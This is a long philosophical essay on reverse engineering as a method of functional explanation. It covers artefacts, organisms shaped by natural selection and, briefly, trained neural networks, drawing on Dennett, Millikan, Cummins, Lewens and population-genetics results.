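# Reverse engineering as a method of explanation: when design by engineers, natural selection or training justifies explaining parts by their functions

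## What reverse engineering is and what it means to explain by function

Reverse engineering is the practice of examining a finished thing to work out what its parts are, what they do and why they are there. In *Reverse Engineering*, Chikofsky and Cross (2002) explain that the name comes from the hardware trade, especially the study of competitors' products. An engineer faced with an unfamiliar circuit breaks it down into subsystems and parts, on the bench or only in thought, and builds a model of how it operates. Firms sell this as a service. Electronic Design's *Reverse Engineering Delivers Product Knowledge, Aids Technology Spread* lists teardowns, which identify a product's boards and components, as well as signal-path analysis and circuit extraction. The buyers are mostly manufacturers and patent lawyers.

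Biologists have since applied the method to organisms, and cognitive scientists have applied it to the mind. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use it on trained neural networks, whose internal parts they try to identify and explain. In all these fields, the method seems to rest on the assumption that the parts are there because they serve some purpose. This assumption is easy to grant for a rival's circuit board but needs an argument for a liver or a neural network.

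The philosopher Dennett (1994) describes commercial reverse engineering in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, in a passage that Hunt (2001) quotes at length in *Dennett*. Raytheon wants to compete with an electronic widget from General Electric, so it buys several and has its engineers run them, x-ray them and take them apart. The engineers ask why the wires are so heavy, what the extra memory registers are for and why there is a double layer of insulation. They assume these questions have answers because they assume General Electric put nothing in without a reason.

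What the wire does and why GE made it so heavy are different questions. An engineer with a meter can establish from the widget alone that the wire carries current. But GE may have chosen heavy wire because it expected surges or because it had a warehouse full of it, and the wire would be the same either way. Cross, in *Reverse Engineering*, a longer treatment of the software case, puts the two questions at separate levels of understanding and holds that it takes a leap to get from "What does the system (or component) do?" to "Why?". To answer the second, an analyst has to know the setting in which the program operates. Maintainers also want to know which alternatives the programmers rejected and why. The code probably won't record that reasoning, so they have to infer it, which Cross describes as guessing.

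### Three definitions

The standard definition of reverse engineering in software engineering does not mention purpose. Chikofsky and Cross published it in 1990, and the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* reproduces it. Under this definition, the analyst identifies a system's components and their interrelationships, then represents the system "in another form or at a higher level of abstraction". The 1990 taxonomy uses the term "design recovery" for the more ambitious task of adding outside knowledge and deduction to what the system itself shows. But design recovery is only a subset of reverse engineering, and an analyst can do the rest without any view about purposes.

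Dennett requires more of reverse engineering, which for him interprets an artefact through "an analysis of the design considerations that must have governed its creation". Richardson (2002), in *Engineering Design and Adaptation*, a paper about evolutionary biology, defines it as "inferring adaptive function from structure". The investigator infers from anatomy that a trait is an adaptation, meaning that it exists because natural selection favoured one of its effects.

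Miłkowski, in *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, compares the three definitions and finds Chikofsky and Cross's 1990 definition so broad that it hardly excludes anything. It mentions neither function nor any capacity of the whole system. Any explanation of a mechanism by its parts satisfies it, as does most science that deals with complex systems, so calling a particular science reverse engineering in this sense is uninteresting. A geologist who maps the strata of a cliff and draws a simplified diagram of how they lie has arguably met the standard, but would be mistaken to ask what design considerations governed the cliff. An investigator who follows Dennett's or Richardson's definition may look for reasons where there were none. Chikofsky and Cross's definition doesn't carry this risk, so the question of what justifies the method arises only for the two stronger definitions.

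Miłkowski sorts the meanings slightly differently, distinguishing three things people might mean by calling cognitive science reverse engineering. The first is that it infers function from structure, which he considers a substantial claim with many examples in evolutionary psychology. The second is that it uses functional decomposition, dividing a system into parts with separate roles, which he calls close to trivial because nearly everyone in the field does it. The third, which is the one that interests him, is that it rebuilds cognitive systems to understand them. For instance, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon broke human problem solving into single operations that matched what their subjects said aloud, wrote a program that carried out the same operations, and checked its performance against the subjects' reports and eye movements.

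Rebuilding a mechanism is a good test of whether an account of it has gaps. A program that only gives the same outputs for the same inputs shows that there is some way to produce the capacity, but Miłkowski counts a simulation as explanatory only if it also reproduces the causal process. Even a copy that does so doesn't show why the parts are there. Raytheon could build a perfect replica of GE's widget and still not know what GE wanted the heavy wires for.

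### Two concepts of function

A functional explanation accounts for a part by what it is for or by what it contributes to the whole, and philosophers have built a separate concept of function on each. The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Everyone agrees that pumping is its function and the noise is not, but it is hard to say why. Usefulness alone doesn't distinguish the two, because doctors listen to heart sounds, so the noise also helps to keep people alive.

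On the historical view, a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. *Function and Teleology* gives the designed parallel of windscreen wipers, which manufacturers put on cars because they clear water. Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, traces the motivation for the view mainly to Larry Wright's 1973 work. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, states the biological version, known as selected-effect function, on which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. In the fuller wording that Buller quotes, the function is what traits of that type did to help the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and what thereby caused selection of the underlying genes. Past hearts spread because they pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function. The thumping that accompanied it is a by-product because it did nothing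 to spread hearts.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a more general definition, meant to cover screwdrivers and words as well as kidneys. Roughly, an item can get a function in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier items that performed some task, and exist partly because they performed it. Or it may be produced by something else whose own function was to get that task done by making items of this sort. Millikan calls functions of the second kind derived functions, and they allow even the first item of its kind to have a function.

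Cummins (1975) argues in *Functional Analysis* that scientists who talk about functions are mostly explaining how a system manages to do something, rather than why its parts are present. They do this by analyzing one of the system's capacities into simpler ones. Relative to such an analysis, a part functions as, say, a pump if it can pump in the system and if the analysis correctly explains the larger capacity partly by citing the pumping. An assembly line, for example, can produce cars because each station can do its own small task and the tasks follow in a certain order. This concept, called causal-role function, makes no reference to history. Few philosophers of biology have favored it, but Amundson and Lauder argue in *Function without purpose* that it is central to some of the research biologists do.

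A part's causal-role function depends on which capacity the investigator wants to explain, and an investigator could choose to explain the sounds of the circulatory system. Each part makes its own sound, and the heart produces the throb, which would then count as its function. Cummins accepts this but replies that such an analysis has little value. An analysis is worth more when the simple capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain, and different in kind, so that most of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. Explaining a noise by smaller noises meets these criteria poorly. Cummins concedes that this is a matter of degree, so the heart's noise-making is a poor candidate for a function but is not ruled out.

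The sharpest disagreement is over whether a part's function can explain why it is there. Cummins thinks it can do so only for artefacts. If a visitor asks why a sundial has an upright piece, "to cast a shadow on the dial" is a good answer because it gives the reason of whoever put it there. Suppose instead that a slab fell on an old mosaic when the building collapsed, and the local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time may well be the slab's function by now, but the slab isn't there because it casts a shadow. Cummins thinks hearts are like the slab, since no one placed them. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues that a structure cannot perform its function until it exists, so performing that function cannot explain why the structure exists.

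Millikan's definition seems to answer the point about timing, because the pumping that explains a heart was done by the earlier hearts it was copied from, and so came before it. The definition does not settle whether copying and selection explain a part's presence in the same sense as a sundial maker's reason does.

The two concepts of function also differ on broken parts. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but Millikan points out that pumping is still clearly its function, just as a can opener that will not open cans is still for opening cans. A selected-effect theorist can easily agree, because the defect does not change the heart's history of selection. Cummins's definition requires that the part *can* do the thing in question, so a heart that cannot pump seems to lose that function and therefore cannot malfunction. Conley describes this conclusion as a near-universal consensus, but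 disputes it. Whether a heart can pump depends on the conditions. A failing heart cannot pump efficiently unaided but can do so with drugs or surgery, so it may have the capacity that the analysis cites while lacking the one that doctors expect. This reply is weaker for a heart beyond all treatment, because it is less obvious which capacity remains.

Paul Sheldon Davies argues that selected-effect accounts have no room for malfunction either. The dispute is about whether a broken heart still belongs to the kind that has the function. In *Malfunction defended*, Sullivan-Bissett (2016) replies with two conditions for belonging to a functional kind, both of which a malfunctioning trait can meet. Malfunction therefore counts in favour of selected-effect function, though less decisively than Millikan's examples suggest.

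### Optimisation without a designer

A part has a selected-effect function only if its past effects made a difference to whether it was kept. A designer's choice can provide such a history, and so, possibly, can an optimisation process, which favours some designs over others because they do better by some standard. The simplest kind is generate-and-test, which means producing variants without knowing which will work, trying them, and keeping those that pass. A cook might change one ingredient of a stew at random each night and keep the change only if the diners leave less on their plates. After a year the stew would be better, even if the cook had no ideas about flavour. If turmeric stayed in the recipe because people liked its taste, then its taste is why it is in the pot, and the yellow colour is a by-product.

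Dennett describes evolution in similar terms. It has no foresight and produces vast numbers of designs, most of them hopeless. Human engineers try to shield subsystems from one another and give each a single job, because they cannot foresee how the parts will interfere. Evolution does neither, so it can keep the rare side effect that turns out to be useful, and evolved parts often have several functions.

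Optimisation by small steps can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change would improve even though a better, quite different design exists. A shipwright who only adjusts the size, number and angle of the blades on a paddle wheel will end up with an excellent paddle wheel but never a propeller. A functional explanation can therefore say that the ship has these paddles because they work better than the similar designs the shipwright tried, but not because paddles are the best way to drive a ship.

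Neural networks come out of a related process. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into output numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed simple function to the total. Large networks have billions of weights, and no one sets them by hand. They usually start out random. The developers choose a training objective, a numerical score such as the average error *L* on a set of examples, and a computer calculates how *L* would respond to a tiny change in each weight. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

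new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many times, a procedure called gradient descent. Like the shipwright, it works by small steps, and it can settle in a local optimum. The calculation indicates which way to move, so gradient descent does not try changes blindly and throw away the failures, as the cook does.

### What structure can reveal about origin

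A system's origin determines whether someone can work out from its structure why a part is there. There must be a reason why the part is there, and in the fallen slab's case there is none. The structure must also contain evidence of that reason, which old computer code often doesn't, even though its programmers had their reasons.

Millikan has a thought experiment that separates structure from origin. Suppose that scattered molecules come together by accident to form an exact double of a living person. The thing in the double's chest pumps blood as well as any heart, but on Millikan's account it has no proper function, because it was not copied from anything. An anatomist who dissected both the double and the original would find no difference. Dissection alone therefore cannot logically guarantee a conclusion about a part's selected-effect function.

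Millikan is untroubled by this, because such doubles do not occur. Nothing nearly as complex and well organised as a human body has ever existed without the right kind of history, so in practice organisation is a reliable sign of function, much as red litmus paper is a sign of acid. Millikan extends the claim to anything with an "interesting" causal role. The extended claim depends heavily on what counts as interesting, since clouds have a causal role in the water cycle, as producers of rain, yet Millikan holds that they have no purpose at all. *Perverse Engineering*, a paper on the method's use in evolutionary psychology and elsewhere, is far more pessimistic, arguing that reverse engineering can show neither whether selection favoured a trait nor why. This is mainly because traits that selection favoured for the same function need not share any nontrivial properties, in which case there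 is no general mark of a function for an investigator to look for.

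## Why the method works on things made by a rational designer

Engineers who take apart a rival's product seldom question whether its structure reflects its purpose. When Raytheon's engineers ask why the wires in a General Electric widget are so heavy, they expect an answer. Their confidence comes from what they know about General Electric rather than from the widget. They assume that competent people built it to do a job, and that such people don't usually choose heavy wire without a reason.

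In the passages that Hunt quotes, Dennett also uses an example to show how far a task can determine its solution. If five separate teams are asked to design a wooden bridge to span a particular gorge and carry a particular maximum load, their designs will probably be very similar. Engineers know the strengths and weaknesses of wood well, and there are only so many efficient ways to exploit them. The result becomes more predictable as the task has more constraints and a tighter specification.

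A rational designer reasons from a problem to its solution. A reverse engineer reasons from the solution back to the problem, which works only if different problems would have led to noticeably different solutions. Even if everyone who faced problem P would build S, everyone who faced problem Q might build S too. For example, if five teams needed a bridge for cattle and five others needed one for carts, all ten might build nearly identical bridges, and nobody could tell from a finished bridge which purpose it was built for.

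### What the analyst has to assume

Dennett does not set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need four assumptions:

- The designer had a goal for the device.
- The designer knew which means would serve that goal.
- Parts cost money, weight or effort, so the designer had a reason to leave out any that did nothing.
- The designer worked under constraints, such as the available materials, that the analyst can find out about.

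If all these conditions hold, a part that was expensive to include probably does something useful, and an analyst who knows the constraints has a fair chance of working out what it does. If any one of the conditions is missing, the inference fails, though not always in the same way.

Parts can do things even when no goal guided their arrangement. If a toddler presses toy bricks together at random, some bricks will hold up others, and an engineer could calculate the load on each. But no purpose explains why the red brick is at the bottom. The goal can also change during a project. Dennett describes a design process in which a client sets the task and the teams lower down find good reasons to change it. One imaginary client asks for a solar-powered elevator and eventually agrees to a wind-powered escalator. Someone who took the escalator apart might be able to work out the final brief, but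 couldn't tell that the client had first asked for an elevator.

A designer with false beliefs about how to reach a goal will include parts that don't serve it. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, mention online software that asks customers for their country and then separately for their state, which puzzles Europeans. The second question is useless in a sale to Denmark, and it makes sense only in light of the designer's beliefs. Presumably the designer had American addresses in mind. So an analyst can still explain the parts a mistaken designer included, but has to know what the mistakes were.

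Even a perfectly competent designer has no reason to remove idle parts if they cost nothing. A manufacturer with a cheap model and an expensive one may use the same circuit board in both, because one production run costs less than two. The cheap model will have sockets that are never used. They are there because of how the board is manufactured, so an analyst who had only the cheap model could spend a long time looking for what they contribute to it.

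The remaining assumption is that the analyst knows what constraints the designer faced. Lewens, in *Organisms and Artifacts*, a book on the analogy between evolution and design, points out that the ancient Greeks would not have thought of covering furniture in PVC. An analyst who didn't realise this would look for the advantages of the material they used instead, and might well find some.

Lewens gives four possible reasons why a designer made one thing rather than another that looks better. The designer may never have thought of the better option, though nothing prevented its use. Some constraint may have ruled it out. It may not have been better, because the analyst missed part of the problem. Or the designer may have thought of it and then forgotten it because of some random event. Suppose a painter used a dull pigment where a brighter one would seem to suit the picture. An analyst who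 trusts the painter's judgement will conclude that the bright pigment was unavailable or that the dull one was right for the picture. But painters also overlook things, and Lewens notes that they sometimes pick up whichever pigment is nearest.

### The argument in numbers

An invented example shows how much depends on the designer's care. An analyst finds a thick wire in a device. Either the wire has to carry a high current, which would be a good reason for the thickness, or there is no reason for it. Before taking the thickness into account, the analyst thinks these equally likely. A careful designer uses thick wire with probability 0.95 where the current is high and with probability 0.05 where it isn't. The analyst can then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

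odds after seeing the wire = odds before × P(thick | high current) / P(thick | no reason)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so even odds become 19 to 1, which is a probability of 0.95 that the wire carries a high current. An identical wire would be weaker evidence if the designer were careless and used thick wire with probability 0.6 where the current is high and 0.4 where it isn't. The ratio would then be only 1.5, and the probability would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6.

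The table adds two more invented cases. In one, the analyst doesn't know which kind of designer made the device and gives each kind an even chance. In the other, the designer is careful but has a warehouse full of thick wire and would have to buy thin wire.

| Designer | P(thick), high current | P(thick), no reason | Likelihood ratio | Probability of high current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 |
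| Careless | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Careful or careless, at even odds | 0.775 | 0.225 | 3.4 | 0.78 |
| Careful, with a warehouse full of thick wire | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.51 |

The designer with the warehouse is as rational as the careful one in the top row, yet the wire is almost worthless as evidence. Rationality makes structure informative about purpose only when it leads the designer to do different things in different circumstances. A designer who has a goal and knows how to reach it will fit thick wire where the device needs it, which keeps the first probability high. Cost keeps the second probability low by discouraging the designer from using thick wire where the device doesn't need it. The analyst uses knowledge of the constraints to work out which row of the table applies.

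A conclusion about a part can be uncertain even when the designer was careful. If only one in twenty wires in devices of this sort carries a high current, the prior odds that a given wire does are 1 to 19, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises the probability to only 0.5.

Trusting the designer completely is also dangerous. An analyst who takes "GE did nothing in vain" literally must assign zero probability to a part having no purpose, and no evidence can raise that probability. The analyst will then find a purpose for every part, even one that has none. In a story Dennett tells to make a different point, a speech-recognition system connected to a chess program makes a similar mistake during a demonstration, when it interprets a general clearing his throat as "Pawn to King-4".

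The example's biggest simplification is that it allows only one possible reason for thick wire. The designer might instead have been worried about occasional surges. A careful designer would be about as likely to use thick wire for that reason, so the likelihood ratio between the two reasons is close to 1. The designer's rationality is good evidence that the wire is thick for *some* reason, but the analyst needs other evidence to find out which.

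### Why engineered parts come apart cleanly

The argument so far is about single parts, but a device may have thousands, and an analyst wouldn't get far if each part's job depended on all the others. Even 40 parts make 780 pairs that might interact, before counting interactions among three or more. Engineers who study other engineers' products rarely face this problem in full, and Dennett offers an explanation.

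Engineers usually shield subsystems from one another and give each a single job, to prevent interference they can't foresee. Suppose one team designs a car's heater and another its radio, and the heater's fan motor fills the radio with static. Neither team was in a position to notice the problem, because one was thinking about warmth and the other about reception. Dennett thinks the only practical protection is to make the boundaries between subsystems match the "epistemic boundaries of their creators", meaning the limits of what each designer knew about.

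Designers build systems from largely independent parts with one job each for their own purposes, but this also makes functional decomposition possible for later analysts. An analyst can take the radio out of a car, test it on a bench and expect it to behave much as it did in the dashboard. If the designers gave each subsystem one job, an analyst who finds something useful that a subsystem does has probably also found why it is there. When a part does several useful things, any one of them might be an unintended benefit.

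A single part is informative because the designer was competent, whereas subsystems can be separated cleanly because the designer's knowledge was limited. An engineer who could foresee every interaction would need much less insulation between subsystems, and could save weight and money by letting parts share jobs. The machine might well be better, but it would be harder to reverse engineer. Real engineers do combine functions when the saving is large and they understand the interaction well. Airliners, for example, carry fuel inside their wings, so the same structure provides lift and serves as a tank. Functional decomposition should therefore work best on things built by many people, none of whom understood the whole. Dennett expects it to fit few evolved systems, which had no such builders.

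### How the method misleads on artefacts

Lewens thinks that reverse engineering can mislead people about organisms, and that it also misleads them about artefacts if they apply it without reflection. Critics of its use in biology often complain that it treats organisms as though they were well-designed artefacts, but he thinks they overestimate how well it works on artefacts.

Suppose we know only that a structure is rigid and flat and stands on four ten-foot poles. It might be a platform for making speeches, a shelter from the rain or sun, a collector of solar energy or the helipad of an oil rig. Even a careful designer could have built it for any of these purposes, because many combinations of a problem and a set of constraints lead to the same object. If the structure turns out to stand on an oil rig and have a large "H" written across it, its purpose is easy to infer, but only for someone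 who already knows what the "H" is likely to mean.

Lewens suggests that this is why inferring an object's purpose often feels effortless. People mostly examine things from their own design tradition and use what they know about it without noticing. Raytheon's engineers presumably trained at the same sort of universities as General Electric's and bought parts from the same suppliers. Experiments on programmers reading unfamiliar code have tested how much such shared conventions help. The same confidence can mislead an analyst studying an object from an unfamiliar tradition, because the analyst will apply rules that hold only in their own.

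The art historian Michael Baxandall, whom Lewens discusses at length, shows how much outside information a careful analyst may need. Baxandall treats the Forth Bridge in Scotland as the solution to a problem. Anyone can see the solution, but the problem is not visible "except in the guise of a mile of water". To work out what it was, he studies the circumstances of the bridge's designer, Benjamin Baker, including the resources Baker had and anything that might have led Baker to prefer one solution to another. He applies the same method to Piero della Francesca's painting *The Baptism of Christ*, and warns that such pictures seem much more familiar to modern viewers than they are. Lewens adds that it helps a great deal to know which other designs the finished one competed with, since this rules out many accounts of what the problem was.

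Knowing the purpose in advance doesn't remove the difficulty. Lewens imagines visitors from another planet who learn that a car is for transporting people and their shopping. Before seeing it, they might as easily expect roller skates, a canoe or a horse. Nor would they predict bright red paint or small Ferrari badges, which are there for reasons of taste and status. Some might argue that the car must contain a special mechanism for parallel parking, since cars can do it, but the general controls already cover that task.

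An artefact also has to balance several criteria, so a part may be a compromise that looks wrong by any one of them. Dennett had already accepted much of this. He observes that sensible reverse engineers allow for historical accident and improvised, second-best solutions even in artefacts, and he takes this as a reason to think the same techniques can work on organisms. He and Lewens disagree less about the method than about how often an analyst has the information to use it properly.

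That information is usually easier to get for artefacts. Lewens holds that organisms and artefacts raise the same types of problem for the analyst, but not necessarily to the same degree. He also thinks that the artefact model, his name for treating organisms as designed objects, has faults of its own. A car's wheels and carburettor can come from different designers and have separate histories, whereas an organism's traits do not evolve independently of one another. The philosopher Wouters, reviewing the book, complains that Lewens claims important similarities between evolution and design without listing them. If so, the defence is incomplete, because showing that the method has the same faults in both fields does not show that it has the same merits.

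### How much the analyst can learn without the designer

All of these failures affect what Lewens calls strong reverse engineering, which tries to infer the problem a design was meant to solve. In his weak form, the analyst assumes that every part has a purpose only to find out what the parts contribute. Raytheon's engineers could be wrong about the design problems General Electric faced and still discover what each part contributes to how the widget runs. They might even find, and copy, a useful effect General Electric never intended.

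The weak method does not require a designer. A medical researcher can ask what each part of a tumour contributes to the spread of cancer cells, and a geologist can ask what each part of a glacier contributes to erosion. Lewens thinks the idea of a designer only encourages us here not to dismiss any part too soon. Wouters goes further about biology. He thinks biologists talk about functions mainly to understand how organisms are organised, and that any analogy between evolution and the design process plays no role in this.

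Still, even the weak method is more productive when a rational designer made the object. The maker of a device had to pay for each part, so a search for what each part contributes will usually succeed. Someone who searches a glacier in the same way will find many lumps of ice that make no particular difference.

Vermaas and colleagues reach a similar division, but start instead from what Dennett calls the design stance. Someone taking this stance predicts what a thing will do by assuming that it has a purpose, that its parts have functions suited to that purpose, and that they are working properly. For example, someone who knows the function of each part of a radio can predict its behavior without calculating its physics. Dennett contrasts the design stance with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of nature, and the intentional stance, which treats the thing as a rational agent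 with beliefs and goals.

The authors find that Dennett is inconsistent about whether the design stance involves a designer. He sometimes argues that designers' intentions are irrelevant, since people can use an old iron as a doorstop or anchor a boat with a mainframe computer. But he also describes reverse engineering as reconstructing the reasons that the original engineers had. Vermaas and colleagues therefore propose two stances:

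- In the *teleological design stance*, the analyst assigns a purpose to the thing and functions to its parts, without assuming anything about what a designer wanted.
- In the *intentional designer stance*, the analyst assumes that a rational agent with goals and beliefs of its own assigned them.

Engineers use "function" in both senses. When they say that a door buzzer's function is to make a sound, they normally mean that its designer gave it that function. But if investigators trace a gas tank explosion to a spark from an electrical switch, they may report that the switch functioned as a detonator without implying that anyone designed it to be one. Vermaas and colleagues note two exceptions, criminal investigations and reverse engineering, where it matters whether somebody meant the switch to do that.

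The two stances can also give different answers about the same object. Archaeologists have found Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper that could have worked as electric batteries. Someone who goes by what the vessels are best suited to do may conclude that they were for producing electricity. A rival hypothesis is that they held sacred scrolls, and that the makers included the metals because they believed the metals protected the scrolls from divine terror. Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen used the case in 2008 to argue that archaeologists cannot rely on judgements of suitability alone, and Vermaas and colleagues agree. The vessels would produce the same current on either hypothesis, so the hypotheses differ only in what the makers believed and wanted.

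But an analyst often has no evidence of what the makers wanted apart from how well the thing does various jobs. *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (Dennett 1990) opens with a remark by the critics Wimsatt and Beardsley that we infer a maker's intention only because the artefact works. This is a reasonable description of how the inference usually starts, and the intention can still be what the analyst wants to know. Performance is good evidence of intention when analyst and designer have similar beliefs about what works, as at Raytheon and General Electric, but poor evidence otherwise. Vermaas and colleagues suggest that if the functions that seem best to the analyst lead to wrong predictions, the analyst should look for others that would have seemed best to someone with the designer's knowledge.

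Reverse engineering therefore needs only the teleological design stance to establish what the parts of an artefact do, which may be enough for a firm that wants to build a competing product. To explain why the parts are there, it needs the intentional designer stance. Some philosophers think these are a single stance. Matthew Ratcliffe argues that nobody can see a thing as designed without treating its designer as an agent, and Jerry Fodor argues that the notion of design presupposes an agent. Vermaas and colleagues accept this for the intentional designer stance, where it is true by definition, but see no reason to accept it for the teleological design stance. If Ratcliffe and Fodor were right about both, a biologist could not ask what a liver is for without treating natural selection as an agent. Dennett is willing to do roughly that, and often writes of "Mother Nature" as the designer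 of organisms.

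## Whether natural selection counts as a design process

When Dennett calls Mother Nature a designer, he means that natural selection does enough of what a designer does for biologists to ask what the liver is for and expect an answer, even though no one planned the organ. Selection has no goals or beliefs, so the argument from a rational designer applies to organisms only if something else can replace the designer's reasoning.

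### Reasons that nobody had in mind

Herbert Simon described designing as a cycle of generate-and-test and thought evolution fitted the same scheme. Mutation and sexual reproduction generate variants, and the environment tests them, since some leave more offspring than others. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described a more general process, which he called blind variation and selective retention. This process needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting among the variants, and a way of preserving and copying those selected. Campbell called the variation "blind" because a variant is no more likely to appear when it would help than when it wouldn't, just as colder winters do not make mutations for thicker fur more common.

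Blind search for a complicated solution is hopeless if partial success can't be detected. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations one by one would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. But if a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 attempts. Similarly, selection can produce complicated organs only where partial progress brings some advantage. An eye that can only tell light from dark is already useful, so it can spread, and later improvements can build on it.

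A trait that spreads by natural selection can have a reason that nobody ever thought of. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The chick doesn't know that the eggs contain rivals for its foster parents' attention. It rolls them out because past chicks that did so got more food and left more offspring. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale.

A trait has such a reason only if it spread because of one effect rather than another. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the difference with a toy tube of balls, divided by partitions with holes in them. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these are all green. There has been selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because a small red ball would also have fallen through and a large green one would not. Dennett relies on this distinction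 and holds that without it nobody could defend the claim that eyes are for seeing.

Sober doubts that a filter explains as much as people suppose. If a school admits only children who can read, the admissions test explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can, since each learned somewhere else. Neander replies that selection repeated over many generations does more than filter. Once simple eyes are common, there are far more animals in which a mutation could produce a slightly better eye, so earlier selection helps to explain how the better eye arose. Similarly, fixing one dial of the safe makes it much more likely that the next few turns will open the door.

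### One generation of selection

People who think of selection as a designer often say that it optimises. In the simplest case they can prove it. Suppose that a very large population contains two types of organism. The first has a fitness of 1.1, meaning that it leaves 1.1 offspring on average, and the second has a fitness of 1.0. The first type makes up a tenth of the population, so the mean fitness is

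0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.01

In the next generation, the first type's share is 0.11/1.01, or about 0.1089, and mean fitness rises by about 0.00089 to about 1.0109.

This rise equals the variance in fitness divided by the mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009, and 0.0009/1.01 is about 0.00089. The same holds for any number of types. If type *i* has share *pᵢ* and fitness *wᵢ*, and the mean fitness is *w̄*, then its share in the next generation is *pᵢwᵢ*/*w̄*, and

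new mean − old mean = (Σ *pᵢwᵢ*² − *w̄*²)/*w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄*

A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the remaining organisms are equally fit. In the example, the fitter type makes up over 99 per cent of the population after 72 generations.

The proof assumes that offspring are exactly like their parents, that the fitness of each type never changes, and that the population is large enough for luck not to matter. It also covers only the types that are present. If a third type with a fitness of 1.5 is possible but never arises, the population's average fitness will settle at 1.1.

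Luck matters a great deal for new variants, because each one begins as a single copy. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation which gives its bearers 1 per cent more offspring has only about a 2 per cent chance of becoming established, even in a large population. Otherwise it disappears, usually within a few generations, because its few carriers happen not to pass it on. So useful new variants are usually lost despite selection, and the same mutation may have to occur dozens of times before it spreads.

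### When mean fitness falls

The assumption that fitness stays constant fails whenever an organism's success depends on what others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that animals meet in random pairs and that each would otherwise have 10 offspring. A cooperator gives its partner 3 more and has 1 fewer itself, while a defector gives nothing. If 90 per cent of the animals cooperate, cooperators have 11.7 offspring on average and defectors have 12.7, for a mean of 11.8. Defectors therefore spread, and in the next generation only 89.2 per cent cooperate and the mean falls to about 11.785. It keeps falling towards 10, its value when no cooperators are left.

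The fundamental theorem of natural selection, which R. A. Fisher published in 1930, links the increase in fitness to the genetic variance in fitness. This example looks like a counterexample, but *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, discusses a newer interpretation on which the theorem is exactly true of any evolving population that meets some minimal assumptions. On this interpretation, the theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes directly from the change in gene frequencies, with everything else held fixed, including how other animals behave. In the example, fewer animals lose fitness by cooperating, which by itself raises the mean by 0.0076, the variance divided by the mean (0.09/11.8), as before. But there are also fewer partners providing benefits, which lowers the mean by 0.0229. Interpreted this way, the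 theorem no longer implies that populations become better adapted.

Mean fitness can fall even when no organism's fitness depends on the others. P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that this can happen when two genes interact. In an invented example with simple organisms, one gene has versions A and a, and the other has versions B and b. The combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, while the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.6. At first half the population is AB and half is ab, so the mean is 1. If they mate at random, half of the matings are between AB and ab, and if the two genes are inherited independently, half of the offspring of those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation therefore has a fitness of 0.6, and the mean drops to 0.9. In the generation after that it is about 0.87. The mean falls because sexual reproduction breaks up the matched combinations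 faster than selection can restore them.

A single gene can cause a different problem when the fittest individuals carry two different versions of it. People with one copy of the sickle-cell version of a haemoglobin gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. If, for simplicity, fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1.0 with one and 0.2 with two, selection brings the frequency of the sickle-cell version to one in nine and holds it there. About 79 per cent of people are then born with no copies, 20 per cent with one and just over 1 per cent with the disease. Mean fitness is as high as it can be given the way people inherit genes, but four out of five people lack the best combination. An investigator who asked what the disease is for would be looking for a function that doesn't exist, because the disease is a by-product of the protection.

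### Organisms as maximising agents

Population geneticists tend to distrust the idea that selection maximises fitness. Many other biologists still assume that an animal will behave as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness, and ask which of the available strategies would do that best. Birch distinguishes four claims that people confuse. Two are about the mean fitness of a population, and two are about individuals that behave like maximising agents. In each pair, one claim is about where evolution comes to rest and the other is about the direction in which it moves. Birch argues that all four face serious, though somewhat different, problems, and that none entails any of the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, when only defectors are left, each animal is doing the best it can for itself, but the population's mean fitness is as low as it can get.

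The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify talk of individuals as maximising agents in a programme called Formal Darwinism. Birch (2013), in *Selection and maximization*, describes it as an attempt to reconcile population genetics with the maximisation of fitness. Grafen starts from the Price equation, an exact formula for the change that selection causes in the average value of a trait. For a gene with fair inheritance it gives

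change in frequency = Cov(*w*, *g*)/*w̄*

where *w* is an individual's number of offspring and *g* is the proportion of its copies that are of the version in question. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of that version tend to have more offspring. Grafen then describes an imaginary agent with a set of available strategies and a quantity to maximise, and proves several links between the two descriptions. If every individual does as well as its available strategies allow, selection will change no gene's frequency and no new variant could spread. Conversely, if selection is changing no frequencies and no possible variant could spread, every individual must be doing as well as it can.

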